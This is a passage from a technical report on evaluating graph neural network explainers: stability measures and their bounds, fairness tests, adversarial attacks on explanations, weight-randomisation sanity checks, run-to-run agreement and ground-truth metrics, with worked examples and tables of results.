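| Cosine distance between edge masks | 0.005 | 0 |
| Spearman correlation between edge rankings | 0.95 | 1 |
| Share of the top five edges kept | 0.80 | 1 |
| Share of the explanation's nodes kept | 1.00 | 1 |

Comparing nodes shows no change, because both explanations cover nodes 1 to 5. That is enough for an evaluator who only wants to know which atoms or people the model relied on, but one who cares about structure needs to compare edges.

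Each measure also needs its own baseline. Two long masks filled with independent random scores between 0 and 1 have a cosine distance of only about 0.25, so a distance of 0.2 is nearly as bad as chance. If both masks are hard and contain the same number of edges, the cosine distance is exactly 1 minus the top-*k* overlap, so two random selections of a quarter of the edges have an expected distance of 0.75. Rank correlation has a chance level of 0 for graphs of any size, but low-ranked edges can dominate it, as they can in the correlation version of contrastivity.

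Top-*k* overlap seems the most relevant measure for an explanation shown to people as a subgraph, provided the evaluator uses the same *k* as the display. It can exaggerate a change when two edges with nearly equal scores fall on either side of the cutoff. Reporting the overlap at several values of *k* would reveal this. In the running example, the overlap rises from 0.80 at five edges to 1 at seven.

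### Other measures called stability

Yuan and colleagues measure stability by checking explanations against the known answer. They alter each graph ten times, compute the explanation's accuracy each time, and take the absolute value of the average change. If accuracy rises by 0.3 in half the cases and falls by 0.3 in the other half, the score is 0, the best possible. An explanation can also switch from one wrong set of edges to another without affecting the score. In their experiments, DeepLift was the most stable method but much less accurate than the others, and more accurate methods tended to be less stable, partly because accuracy that is already low can't fall much further.

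*GOAt* (2024) uses the word for agreement across different graphs. Its score is the share of graphs whose explanation is one of the *k* most common patterns:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k} N_{S_i}$$

*N* is the number of graphs and $N_{S_i}$ is the number explained by the pattern $S_i$. Suppose an explainer returns the complete house for 60 of 100 graphs, the house without its floor for 25, and a different shape for each of the other 15. With *k* = 2, its stability is (60 + 25)/100 = 0.85. An explainer that always returned a single edge would score 1, because all single edges have the same shape. The score is also inappropriate for a class with many patterns, since a faithful explainer should return many of them.

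*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (July 2026), which proposes SeeExplainer, uses yet another definition of stability: the average difference between the fidelity at each sparsity level and the mean fidelity over all levels. The differences must be absolute, since signed ones would always average to 0. For the two explainers compared earlier at four sparsity levels, A scores 0.06 and B scores 0.22, so A is more stable by this measure.

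This test doesn't change the graph, so it doesn't measure stability under perturbations. An explainer with a fidelity+ of 0.05 at every level would get a perfect score. The paper reports values close to 0 for SeeExplainer and attributes them to its explanations being unaffected by parameter settings, whereas those of a competitor, Eig-Search, depend on a size parameter *k*. This makes the comparison uninformative, because an explainer that returns the same subgraph at every requested size necessarily has constant fidelity. Fidelity ought to change when a reader asks for a much smaller explanation.

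### Bounds on how far an explanation can move

Experiments only cover the changes that someone tried. Agarwal and colleagues instead derive upper limits on instability for one explainer from each of three families. For the plain gradient with respect to a node's features, the limit is

$$\|\nabla_{x_{u'}} f - \nabla_{x_u} f\| \le \gamma\, \|x_{u'} - x_u\|, \qquad \gamma = \|y_u - \hat{y}_u\|\,\|W_{\text{fc}}\|\,\|W_a\|^2$$

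for a network with one round of message passing. Here $x_u$ and $x_{u'}$ are the node's features before and after the change, $y_u$ is the true label written as a list of 0s and a 1, $\hat{y}_u$ is the list of predicted probabilities, $W_{\text{fc}}$ holds the weights of the final classifier, and $W_a$ holds the weights that a node applies to its own features. Each further round multiplies $\gamma$ by the norm of another weight matrix.

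Suppose there are two classes and the model gives a node's correct class a probability of 0.90, so that $\|y_u - \hat{y}_u\|$ is 0.14, and the two weight matrices have norms of 2 and 3. Then $\gamma$ is 0.14 × 2 × 3², or about 2.5. If the features move by a distance of 0.1, the gradient moves by at most 0.25. Gradients are therefore stable when the weights are small and the predictions are correct and confident.

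The proof assumes that the predicted probabilities don't change, and it ignores changes to the node's neighbourhood because rewiring is rare. The bound therefore doesn't apply to structural changes. If an edge disappears and the features stay the same, the right-hand side of the bound is 0, but the gradient can still change. The proof also uses softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. With ReLU itself, a neuron's gradient jumps from 0 to its full value as its input crosses 0, so no finite $\gamma$ works in general. The networks in the paper's experiments used ReLU. Agarwal and colleagues found no violations on a graph of 1,000 German bank customers, but this doesn't extend the proof to those networks.

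For GraphMask, the bound concerns the score *z* that determines whether the edge between nodes *u* and *v* can be dropped in layer *l*:

$$|z_{u',v}^{l} - z_{u,v}^{l}| \le C_{\text{SP}}\, C_{\text{LN}}^{l}\, \|W_2^{l}\|\,\|W_1^{l}\|\;\|q_{u',v}^{l} - q_{u,v}^{l}\|$$

The vector *q* joins the representations of the edge's two ends. $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the explainer's own weights, and the two constants *C* limit how much its activation and normalisation functions can magnify a difference. If the product of these four factors is 3 and *q* moves by 0.1, the score moves by at most 0.3. But GraphMask uses the score to decide whether to keep or drop the edge, and that decision could change if the score is within 0.3 of the cutoff. The bound also depends on how far the model's internal representations move, so it doesn't guarantee how far the score will move for a given change to the graph. The proof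 treats the mean and standard deviation used for normalisation as fixed after training, whereas standard layer normalisation recomputes them for every input.

The third explainer, GraphLIME, fits a simpler model to a node's surroundings to find out which features matter. Its bound on the change in a feature's importance is

$$\gamma_2 \cdot \mathrm{tr}\left(\left(\frac{1}{e^{T} W^{-1} e}\right)^{-1} - I\right)$$

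where *e* is a vector of 1s, *I* is the identity matrix, $\gamma_2$ doesn't depend on the noise, and *W* records how the noise changes the similarity between each pair of nodes. The derivation leaves out the penalty that normally keeps GraphLIME's explanations short.

The bound also seems to fail for some kinds of noise. With two nodes, *W* has 1s on its diagonal and a number *w* elsewhere, and the expression in the outer brackets reduces to 2/(1 + *w*) − 1. If the noise makes the nodes more alike, *w* is greater than 1 and the bound is negative, which a distance cannot be. The proof requires *W* to be positive definite, but shows this only for the vector (1, 1). For (1, −1), the quadratic form is 2 − 2*w*, which is negative when *w* is greater than 1.

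There is no stability bound for GNNExplainer or PGExplainer. A useful bound is harder to derive for these methods because their masks come from an optimisation or a trained network rather than a short formula.

### Flipping a protected attribute

A protected attribute is a feature such as race or gender that shouldn't influence a decision. Agarwal and colleagues use two tests of whether explanations reveal its influence. The counterfactual test flips the attribute of one node and measures the distance between the explanations before and after:

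$$\text{counterfactual mismatch} = D(M, M_s)$$

where $M_s$ is the mask after the flip. This is an instability test with one particular perturbation, so the same bounds apply. Flipping an attribute from 0 to 1 moves the features by a distance of exactly 1, so the limit for the gradient is simply $\gamma$, or 2.5 in the example above.

The group test compares the disparity in the model's decisions with the disparity that remains when the model receives only the explanations:

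$$\text{group mismatch} = \left|\mathrm{SP}(\hat{y}) - \mathrm{SP}(\hat{y}^{E})\right|, \qquad \mathrm{SP}(\hat{y}) = \left|P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid s = 0) - P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid s = 1)\right|$$

SP stands for statistical parity, *s* is the protected attribute, and $\hat{y}^{E}$ are the predictions from the explanations. Suppose a model approves loans for 70% of one group and 50% of the other, a gap of 0.20. If it approves 60% and 55% when given only the explanations, the gap is 0.05 and the mismatch is 0.15. The explanations would make the model look fairer than it is. Because the mismatch is calculated from absolute values, it can miss a reversal. If the explanations led to approval rates of 50% for the first group and 70% for the second, the mismatch would be 0, although the advantage had moved to the second group.

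Agarwal and colleagues bound the group mismatch by the errors that the explanations introduce in each group. Their printed proof is invalid because it sets two upper limits on the same quantity equal to each other. For predicted labels, a similar limit follows directly, because a group's approval rate can't change by more than the share of its members whose prediction changed. This is consistent with the correlation of 0.87 between unfaithfulness and group mismatch in their experiments.

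The table shows some of their results for a graph of 18,876 defendants released on bail, with race as the protected attribute. Lower values are better in all columns.

| Explainer | Instability | Counterfactual mismatch | Group mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.046 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.374 | 0.364 | 0.051 |
| PGExplainer | 0.371 | 0.355 | 0.064 |
| GraphMask | 0.251 | 0.013 | 0.060 |
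| Plain gradient | 0.285 | 0.173 | 0.114 |
| GraphLIME | 0.264 | 0.072 | 0.107 |

The value for random edges is what chance predicts. The masks keep the top 25% of entries, and the distance is the share of entries on which two masks differ, so two independent random masks differ on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375 of them on average. GNNExplainer's explanations before and after the change were therefore about as different as if it had picked the edges at random each time. The two credit graphs in the study gave nearly the same figures. Since GNNExplainer starts each optimisation from random values, its explanations might differ this much even without a change to the graph. Explaining the unchanged graph twice would show how much of the difference comes from the random start.

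GNNExplainer's counterfactual mismatch is also close to chance, so it isn't evidence that the explainer responds to race. Instability and counterfactual mismatch had a correlation of 0.85 across the experiments, which is expected because they are two versions of the same measurement.

A low counterfactual score also isn't always good. Agarwal and colleagues define a good explanation as one that changes in proportion to the model's output, but their score measures only the change in the explanation. If a model's decision depends on race, flipping race should change the explanation, and an explainer that correctly shows this would get a worse score.

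*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* uses synthetic graphs in which a protected attribute is either unrelated or strongly related to the label. Explanations should stay the same in the first case and change in the second. Most explainers produced explanations that changed when the attribute was irrelevant and stayed too similar when it mattered. Grad-CAM and PGExplainer did best when the attribute was irrelevant, and PGMExplainer did best when it mattered.

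These two successes may have little to do with fairness. On the graphs with an irrelevant attribute, PGMExplainer's masks changed slightly more than random ones (0.79 against 0.76). An explainer whose masks always change, or hardly ever do, will score well wherever that is the expected result. It is also uncertain whether the masks should change, because the label in these graphs depends on the number of nearby motifs. A model could learn to count motifs and ignore the protected attribute even when the two are related. To settle this, the evaluator would have to check whether flipping the attribute changes the model's output.

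### Attacks on the explanation

Instability is a maximum over nearby graphs, so random changes will usually underestimate it. An attacker searches for the worst change. In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) describe a possible motive. Suppose a GNN flags an account in a social network as malicious, and the explanation consists of its links to other malicious accounts. The owner could add a few links to ordinary users. The account would still be flagged, but the explanation would point to those users and might lead investigators to suspect them.

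Their attacker knows the explanation and the loss that the explainer minimises, but not the explainer's parameters or how it was trained. The attacker may add or delete a few edges, provided that the edges of the original explanation stay in the graph, the model still predicts the correct label, and the distribution of neighbour counts stays nearly the same. Finding the best attack is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general, so the researchers look for an approximate solution.

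The more successful of their two attacks imitates the explainer's training. An explainer that learns a mask raises an edge's score if doing so lowers its loss. The attacker therefore estimates the total score of the original explanation edges by checking how far the loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as these edges are switched on:

$$\text{total score} \approx \frac{r}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathcal{L}(0) - \mathcal{L}(\beta_i)\right]$$

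Here *r* is the learning rate, and $\mathcal{L}(\beta_i)$ is the loss when every explanation edge has the weight $\beta_i$. The attack searches for edges to add and delete that keep this decrease in the loss as small as possible, so that giving the original edges a high score does little to lower the explainer's loss.

The table shows the percentage of the original explanation's edges that are missing from the new one. OGBN-Products is a large network of products. The random changes had to meet the same restrictions as the attack.

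| Explainer | MUTAG, random changes | MUTAG, attack | OGBN-Products, random changes | OGBN-Products, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 35 | 65 | 21 | 42 |
| PGExplainer | 45 | 65 | 8 | 36 |
| GSAT | 26 | 70 | 12 | 32 |

On MUTAG, the attacker changed only two edges. The high figures for random changes suggest that explanations of small molecules are unreliable even without an adversary. Part of the difference may again come from randomness in the explainer, at least for GNNExplainer.

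The altered graphs also affected four explainers of other kinds that the attack hadn't targeted. On MUTAG, these lost 35% to 54% of their explanation edges, compared with 11% to 18% after random changes. When the attacker didn't know the explainer's loss and used a generic one, the three original explainers still lost 43% to 49% of their edges on MUTAG. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) introduces another attack, GXAttack, which assumes the attacker has full access to the model, and recommends adversarial tests for new explainers.

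Li, Pang and colleagues tried two defences and considered neither sufficient. Comparing the altered graphs with the originals didn't expose the attack, because two standard measures of graph similarity stayed above 0.95. Restricting outsiders to the explainer's online interface hides the loss, but the attack with a generic loss doesn't need access to it.

They suggest developing explainers with provable guarantees, for example that at least four of the top five edges will stay in the explanation whichever two edges an attacker changes. Existing proofs for GNNs cover a single label or confidence score, while an explainer returns a score for every edge, so the proofs don't apply directly. Such a guarantee also wouldn't show whether the original five edges were right.

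### Stable but wrong, unstable but right

An explainer can get a perfect stability score by ignoring the model. If it always marks the nodes with the most neighbours, its explanation will stay the same after almost any change elsewhere in the graph. *GRAFT* (2026), which looks for the features that matter to a GNN overall, includes a baseline that selects features by their frequency. Because the baseline does not use the model, it selects the same features for every retrained network, a result the paper calls trivial. Among real explainers, PGExplainer was the most stable in the benchmark from *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, but it was nearly as unfaithful as random explanations.

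In the opposite case, the explanation correctly changes because the model's reasoning has changed. Suppose again that the model recognises a house by looking for any node with three neighbours, and that it outputs the highest value it finds after one round. Nodes 2, 3 and 5 all qualify, and an explainer returns node 2 with its three edges. Deleting edge 1–2 leaves node 2 with only two neighbours, but the model's output stays the same because nodes 3 and 5 still qualify. The explanation must now move to one of those nodes, and an explainer that still returned node 2 would be wrong.

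Whether the instability score penalises this depends on how the evaluator checks the model's behaviour. An evaluator who compares outputs sees no difference and counts the new explanation as unstable. If the evaluator compares node representations instead, nodes 1 and 2 have new values, and a small enough $\delta$ excludes the graph from the test. This stricter check is fairer to explainers, but it also excludes many structural changes, since even a harmless edit changes some node's representation.

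The evaluator can also test both explanations on the altered graph. In this example, the two remaining edges of node 2 don't produce "house" on their own, but the three edges of node 3 do, so the explainer was right to switch. If only the old explanation worked, the explainer would have been wrong to switch. If both worked, the graph would have several adequate explanations, and the explainer would have switched between them for no good reason. This check would be particularly useful for the attacks, which always leave the old explanation in the graph. Li, Pang and colleagues measure only how many edges were replaced. Their altered graphs also affected unrelated explainers, which is consistent with either a weakness that explainers share or a real change in what the model uses.

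## Dependence on the model: random weights, retraining and repeated runs

The tests below keep the graph fixed, unlike stability tests. Replacing the model's weights with random numbers should change the explanation. Retraining the model from a different random start may change it, and running the explainer again on the same model should not.

### Trained and untrained weights

*Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* correlates the attributions for the trained network $f$ with those for an untrained copy $\tilde{f}$:

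$$\text{SC} = \mathbb{E}_{G}\left[\left|\rho\left(\Phi(G, f(G)),\, \Phi(G, \tilde{f}(G))\right)\right|\right]$$

SC stands for "sanity check", and $\rho$ is again the Spearman correlation. The untrained copy has learned nothing about the task, so lower scores are better. The last row of the table, which isn't from the paper, gives the estimate for random rankings used earlier for contrastivity.

| Explainer | Mutagenicity | Reddit | Visual Genome |
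|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.221 | 0.183 | 0.321 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 | 0.537 | 0.375 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.124 | 0.040 | 0.676 |
| PGExplainer | 0.278 | 0.123 | 0.831 |
| CXPlain | 0.327 | 0.696 | 0.266 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.597 | 0.829 | 0.588 |
| RC-Explainer | 0.248 | 0.465 | 0.309 |
| Random ranking (estimate) | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

On Reddit, PGM-Explainer had the best contrastivity of the seven but the worst score on this test. Its explanations differed between classes but hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized. The paper concludes that its own RC-Explainer "safely passes", but it sets no pass mark, and RC-Explainer came third, fourth and second.

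PGExplainer and GNNExplainer did far worse on Visual Genome than on the other data sets. The network used there, APPNP, may be part of the reason. It makes a prediction for each node from its features, then spreads these predictions along the edges by a fixed rule. The rule has no learned weights, so it is the same in both copies.

Loveland, Hiszpanski and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Graph Neural Network Explanations Through Adversarial Training*, ran the random-weights check on a GCN that separates explosives from pharmaceuticals. They trained ten networks and compared each one's explanations with those from 50 random versions. The average correlation was 0.50 for plain gradients and 0.47 for Grad-CAM. Training the networks to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to the node features lowered the correlation for gradients to 0.41 but left Grad-CAM's at 0.47. A chemist who compared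 explanations of 50 molecules without knowing their source usually preferred the gradient maps from the retrained networks. This preference is evidence of plausibility, but the explainer itself hasn't improved, because the preferred maps describe a different network.

### Rankings that come from the graph

Two networks with unrelated weights still pass messages along the same edges. In a network without non-linear functions that adds up messages and then sums over all nodes, the score for class *c* and the sensitivity of node *i* are

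$$\phi_c(X) = \sum_i s_i\,(w_c \cdot x_i), \qquad \|\nabla_{x_i}\phi_c\|^2 = s_i^2\,\|w_c\|^2$$

The vector $w_c$ combines all the weights, while $s_i$ counts the routes by which node *i* reaches the output and depends only on the graph. Changing the weights rescales every node's sensitivity by the same factor, so the node ranking stays the same and SC is exactly 1.

For two rounds on the running example, the $s_i$ are the round-2 values in the first table, where node 3 has the highest value and all five house nodes rank above the chain. An untrained network would therefore produce an explanation that looks perfect, because the house nodes have more and better-connected neighbours. Non-linear functions weaken this effect but don't necessarily remove it. Neither experiment compared the attributions with node degree, so it is unclear how much of the measured correlation comes from this effect.

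The gradient is correct here, since changing node 3's features has the largest effect in both networks. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) objects more generally that evaluators blame the explainer even though the randomised model may still make meaningful predictions. To find out whether the explainer or the model causes the similarity between attributions, an evaluator can delete each edge in turn from both networks. If the effects of deletion correlate at 0.5 between the networks, a faithful explainer's attributions should also correlate at 0.5.

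*GNN-VIEW* (2026) studies a weather-forecasting GNN similar to GraphCast and adds two useful comparisons to the one between trained and random weights. The first compares explanations across random networks from five seeds, where high agreement would suggest that the explanations reflect the graph or the architecture. The second compares explanations with the input, where high agreement would suggest that the explainer mostly copies the data. Integrated gradients and input-times-gradient both did well, and their spatial patterns had almost no similarity to the input.

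How evaluators treat signs can also decide the result. The attributions (4, −3, 2, −1) and (4, 3, −2, −1) have a rank correlation of 0.2, which rises to 1 if the minus signs are dropped. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) cites a finding from image networks that integrated gradients fails the check when evaluators drop the signs but passes when they keep them. SC keeps the signs of the attributions but takes the absolute value of the correlation, so a completely reversed ranking scores the same as an unchanged one.

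Some trained information can also survive the randomisation. In its tests on images, *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves the normalisation layers at their trained values, and it warns that structure from the input can keep the similarity deceptively high. An alternative test trains the copy on shuffled labels, so that it has realistic weights but no real link between inputs and labels to learn. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes both tests as necessary but not sufficient, because an uninformative explainer can pass them. Random rankings pass, for example, and GNNExplainer's scores on Mutagenicity and Reddit are close to the random estimate. GNNExplainer's attributions may have responded to the weights, or they may differ from run to run.

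### Equally accurate models

Consistency measures how similar explanations are across models that do a task equally well. Unlike the previous test, it has no obviously right score, because two models can be equally accurate for different reasons, and a faithful explainer should then give different explanations.

Suppose model A detects complete houses and model B detects any node with three neighbours. If every graph without a house is a plain chain, both are always right. An explainer returns the six house edges for A and the three edges of node 2 for B. Running both models on each explanation alone gives these predictions:

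| Edges kept | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Six house edges | house | house |
| Three edges of node 2 | no house | house |

The smaller explanation, the three edges, works only for B, so the disagreement reflects a real difference between the models. If the explainer had returned the three edges for A and the house for B, it would have been wrong about A. If both explanations worked on both models, the explainer might be choosing between adequate explanations, and repeated runs on one model should show the same switching. A new graph can also reveal the difference without an explainer. Given a node with three long arms, A predicts "no house" and B predicts "house".

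Agreement between explanations can also be a fault, as Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2022) show in *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*. They attached a ring, house or grid to one of three kinds of base graph and trained a network to identify the motif. In a biased version of the data, used to train a second network, each motif tended to appear on a particular base, so the network could use the base as a shortcut. They explained both networks with PGExplainer and with a modified version that also compares internal representations. The AUC measures how well the attributions pick out the motif.

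| | Network trained on unbiased graphs | Network trained on biased graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unbiased graphs | 0.982 | 0.765 |
| Accuracy on biased graphs | 0.978 | 0.994 |
| AUC, PGExplainer | 0.711 | 0.748 |
| AUC, modified PGExplainer | 0.795 | 0.266 |

The two networks are almost equally accurate on biased graphs, and ordinary PGExplainer makes them look alike. The unbiased graphs show that the second network relied partly on the base. The modified PGExplainer reveals this reliance but may exaggerate it. Its AUC of 0.266 means that it usually ranked motif edges below the others, yet the network must have used the motifs, because it still classified 76.5% of them correctly when the base carried no information about them.

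### Repeated runs on one model

Differences between the explanations of two models are hard to interpret if the explainer also gives different results when rerun on the same model. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which GNNExplainer explained the same positive film review twice. The first run selected "definitely win some hearts", while the second selected "win academy awards", from a clause saying that the film won't win any.

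They ran each explainer five times and counted the edge changes needed to turn one run's top *k* edges into another's. They call this "consistency", a term that in this report refers only to comparisons between different models. "Aligned" marks their repaired versions of the explainers.

| Explainer | Tree-Grid, top 1 | Tree-Grid, top 4 | Tree-Grid, top 6 | MUTAG, top 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.86 | 3.14 | 4.39 | 4.78 |
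| GNNExplainer, aligned | 0.72 | 0.53 | 2.21 | 3.95 |
| PGExplainer | 0.74 | 0.46 | 1.38 | 3.42 |
| PGExplainer, aligned | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 1.86 |

Replacing one edge seems to count as two changes, since GNNExplainer scored 1.12 on MUTAG when only the top edge was compared. If so, two runs on a molecule differed in about 2.4 of their top six edges, compared with about 4.8 for random choices from 31 edges. On Tree-Grid, PGExplainer's runs agreed better on the top four edges than on the top edge alone, so a report of agreement between runs should state how many top edges were compared.

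Zhao and colleagues trace the problem to the explainers' training objective, which asks only that the explanation preserve the prediction. Several subgraphs can do that, some because the model has never processed anything like them. The repair requires the explanation to resemble the full graph inside the network as well. They group the representations of many graphs into about 20 clusters and describe each node or graph by its distances *s* to the cluster centres. The penalty for an explanation with distances $\hat{s}$ is

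$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \sum_{l}\sum_{v}\|s_v^{l} - \hat{s}_v^{l}\|^2$$

If the full graph lies at distances (1, 4) from two centres, an explanation at (1.5, 4) has a penalty of 0.25 and one at (3, 2) has a penalty of 8. Any extra rule that favours one subgraph makes runs more alike, so agreement between runs isn't enough to show that the repair works. But accuracy also fell faster when Zhao and colleagues removed edges in the order given by the aligned explainers, which suggests that the attributions improved.

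Running GNNExplainer for longer may not be enough to stabilise its rankings. In a pilot, Di Mauro and colleagues ran it for up to 1,600 epochs (optimisation steps) and couldn't confirm convergence at any length they tried, though this doesn't show that the rankings never converge. The top-ranked edges also differed substantially between restarts. The main GNNExplainer experiment, which compared edge deletion with message suppression, used 100 epochs and five restarts. Even if each run settles on a ranking, different starting values can lead to different rankings. Averaging several runs reduces noise, but for the film review the average would mix two phrases that no single run had combined.

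Other explainers have little randomness, or have it only during training. Once trained, PGExplainer gives the same answer every time, so a fair test has to retrain it. Gradient methods normally give identical results, although Di Mauro and colleagues note that edges with nearly equal scores can swap ranks on different computers.

The usual error bars don't measure how much the explanation of a given graph varies between runs. In their tests of NICE, Luo and colleagues report standard deviations over five seeds, and on the Rings-Count task even the random explainer's F1 score was 41.23 ± 0.08. It chose different edges each time, but its average score over many graphs barely changed. Agreement between runs therefore has to be measured on each graph before averaging.

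### Confidence in single edges

Repeated runs also give each edge a simple confidence score, the share of runs whose explanation includes it. If edge 5–6 appears in three of five runs, its confidence is 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.22. The score measures repeatability, so a wrong edge that the explainer returns in every run still gets a confidence of 1.

ConfExplainer, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the KDD conference in 2025, uses confidence to correct the explainer. Luo and colleagues compared it with nine other methods on eight tasks with known answers, and it ranked second overall, behind NICE, on F1, recall and AUC. On molecules with benzene rings, its F1 was 73.45 against PGExplainer's 64.96, but on the Fluoride task PGExplainer scored higher, 61.79 to 49.97. Its explanations were often good by these measures, but they don't test whether its confidence is reliable.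 Testing that would require checking whether about 80% of the edges with a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

### Separating the sources of variation

A small experiment can show how much of the variation in attributions comes from the edges themselves, from training and from the explainer. The evaluator trains *M* equally accurate models with different seeds and runs the explainer *R* times on each, always for the same graph and class. In this invented example, three models and three runs give edge 5–6 these attributions:

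| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Model 2 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Model 3 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

The variance between runs, $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$, is the average variance within a row, or 0.010. The other two variances need a correction for the noise left in the averages:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{model}} = \mathrm{Var}(\text{model averages}) - \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R}, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{edge}} = \mathrm{Var}(\text{edge averages}) - \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{M} - \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{MR}$$

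The model averages have a variance of 0.040, so $\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$ is 0.037. Suppose the other nine edges vary as much, and the edge averages are the attributions listed in the first section. The variance of these averages is 0.103, which leaves 0.090 for $\sigma^2_{\text{edge}}$. Of the total of the three variances, 66% comes from differences between edges that all the models share, 27% from differences between models and 7% from differences between runs.

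Only the last share is clearly caused by the explainer. To interpret the 27%, the evaluator can delete each edge from the graph, measure the effect on each model's prediction, and divide the variance of these effects in the same way. If the effects hardly differ between models but the attributions do, the explainer amplifies small differences in the weights.

The same runs help with the randomised-weight check if the evaluator adds some untrained networks. Noise lowers every correlation, and a standard correction divides by the agreement between repeated runs:

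$$\rho_{\text{corrected}} \approx \frac{\rho_{\text{trained, untrained}}}{\sqrt{\rho_{\text{trained, rerun}}\;\rho_{\text{untrained, rerun}}}}$$

Suppose an explainer's rankings before and after the weights are randomized correlate at 0.12, and repeated runs on the same network correlate at only 0.15. The corrected value is 0.12 / 0.15 = 0.80, so the explainer fails, although the uncorrected 0.12 looks low enough to pass. The correction needs signed correlations, because absolute values don't average to 0 for unrelated rankings.

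Three models are enough to illustrate the method but too few to estimate the variance between models reliably. If the model averages follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for this variance runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate. With ten models, the number of training seeds that Di Mauro and colleagues used at each depth, the interval runs from about half the estimate to 3.3 times the estimate. Their seeds also changed which graphs were in the training set, so the variation between their models reflects the data as well as the starting weights.

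## Comparison with known correct explanations

An evaluator can measure fidelity, stability or dependence on the model without knowing the correct explanation. Some data sets include this ground-truth explanation, so the evaluator can also measure how much of it the explainer found. This score is easy to understand, but it tests the explainer fairly only if the trained network based its predictions on that explanation.

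### Where the known answers come from

The oldest method is to plant a motif in a graph, as Ying and colleagues did with house-shaped motifs. Li, Yang and colleagues describe two of the variants. Tree-Cycles attaches six-node rings to a binary tree, and BA-Community joins two graphs with planted houses and uses node features to distinguish the two graphs.

ShapeGGen, the generator from *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, produces a large graph with a known answer for every node. It starts many small subgraphs from copies of a motif, grows each one by attaching new nodes, and joins the subgraphs so that every node has between 1 and *K* motifs next to it. A node's label is the number of these motifs minus 1:

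$$y_v = \sum_i \mathbb{1}\left[V_{S_i} \cap N_v \neq \emptyset\right] - 1$$

Here $V_{S_i}$ contains the nodes of motif *i*, and $N_v$ contains the neighbours of node *v*. The standard version has 1,200 subgraphs of about 11 nodes each. Every node has 11 features, four of which are related to its label, so the generator also provides a correct explanation in terms of features.

For nodes, that answer includes every motif node within *L* steps, where *L* is the number of layers in the network, even though the label depends on fewer nodes. Suppose nodes 8 and 9 of the running example belong to a second house. Only the first house is next to node 6, so node 6 has the label 0. With three layers, the answer for node 6 also includes nodes 8 and 9, and an explainer that leaves them out scores lower.

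Molecules offer more realistic graphs. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, labelled 50,000 molecules from the ChEMBL database using seven rules. Three rules check for boron, phosphorus and any halogen, respectively. Two check for larger patterns, one for the double ring called indole and the other for patterns on a list of 480 alerts (PAINS) for compounds that disrupt laboratory tests. The last two check for more than four rings and for a ring of more than six atoms. Because the rules produce the labels, the basis for each label is known. MUTAG's labels come from experiments, so a molecule may be harmful for reasons that the usual list of chemical groups doesn't cover.

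In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) started from a published expert list of substructures found mostly in mutagenic molecules. They removed every mutagenic molecule without a listed substructure and every non-mutagenic molecule with one. The list predicts the label perfectly in the remaining data, but only because they removed every exception.

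### Precision, recall, Jaccard overlap and AUC

Precision is the share of the returned edges that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct edges that the explainer returned. Jaccard overlap combines both kinds of error:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of correct edges returned, *FP* the number of wrong edges returned and *FN* the number of correct edges missed. If an explainer returns six edges and five of them are among the six house edges, *TP* is 5, and *FP* and *FN* are both 1. The Jaccard overlap is then 5/7, or 0.71. The top-6 explanation from the first table of attributions has these counts because it includes the joining edge instead of the floor. The table compares it with other cuts of the same attributions.

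| Explanation | Precision | Recall | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 edges | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Top 6 edges | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Top 7 edges | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Whole graph | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Six random edges (average) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Keeping as many top-ranked edges as the house has, which is the usual practice, gives a lower overlap here than keeping one more or one fewer. The overlap expected by chance also varies with the size of the graph. Six random edges have an average overlap of 0.44 with the house in this graph, but only about 0.03 in a graph of 100 edges. Terminology can also mislead, since Li, Yang and colleagues call precision "accuracy".

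*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* keeps the top 25% of nodes, edges or features in its experiments. For the running example, that is at most three edges, so even a perfect ranking would have a Jaccard overlap of at most 3/6, or 0.50.

The AUC (area under the curve) needs no cut. It is the fraction of pairs of one correct and one wrong edge in which the correct edge scores higher, with ties counted as half. The running example has 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs, and only one is in the wrong order, because the floor (0.45) scores below the joining edge (0.58). The AUC is therefore 23/24, or 0.96. It is undefined for a graph with no correct edges.

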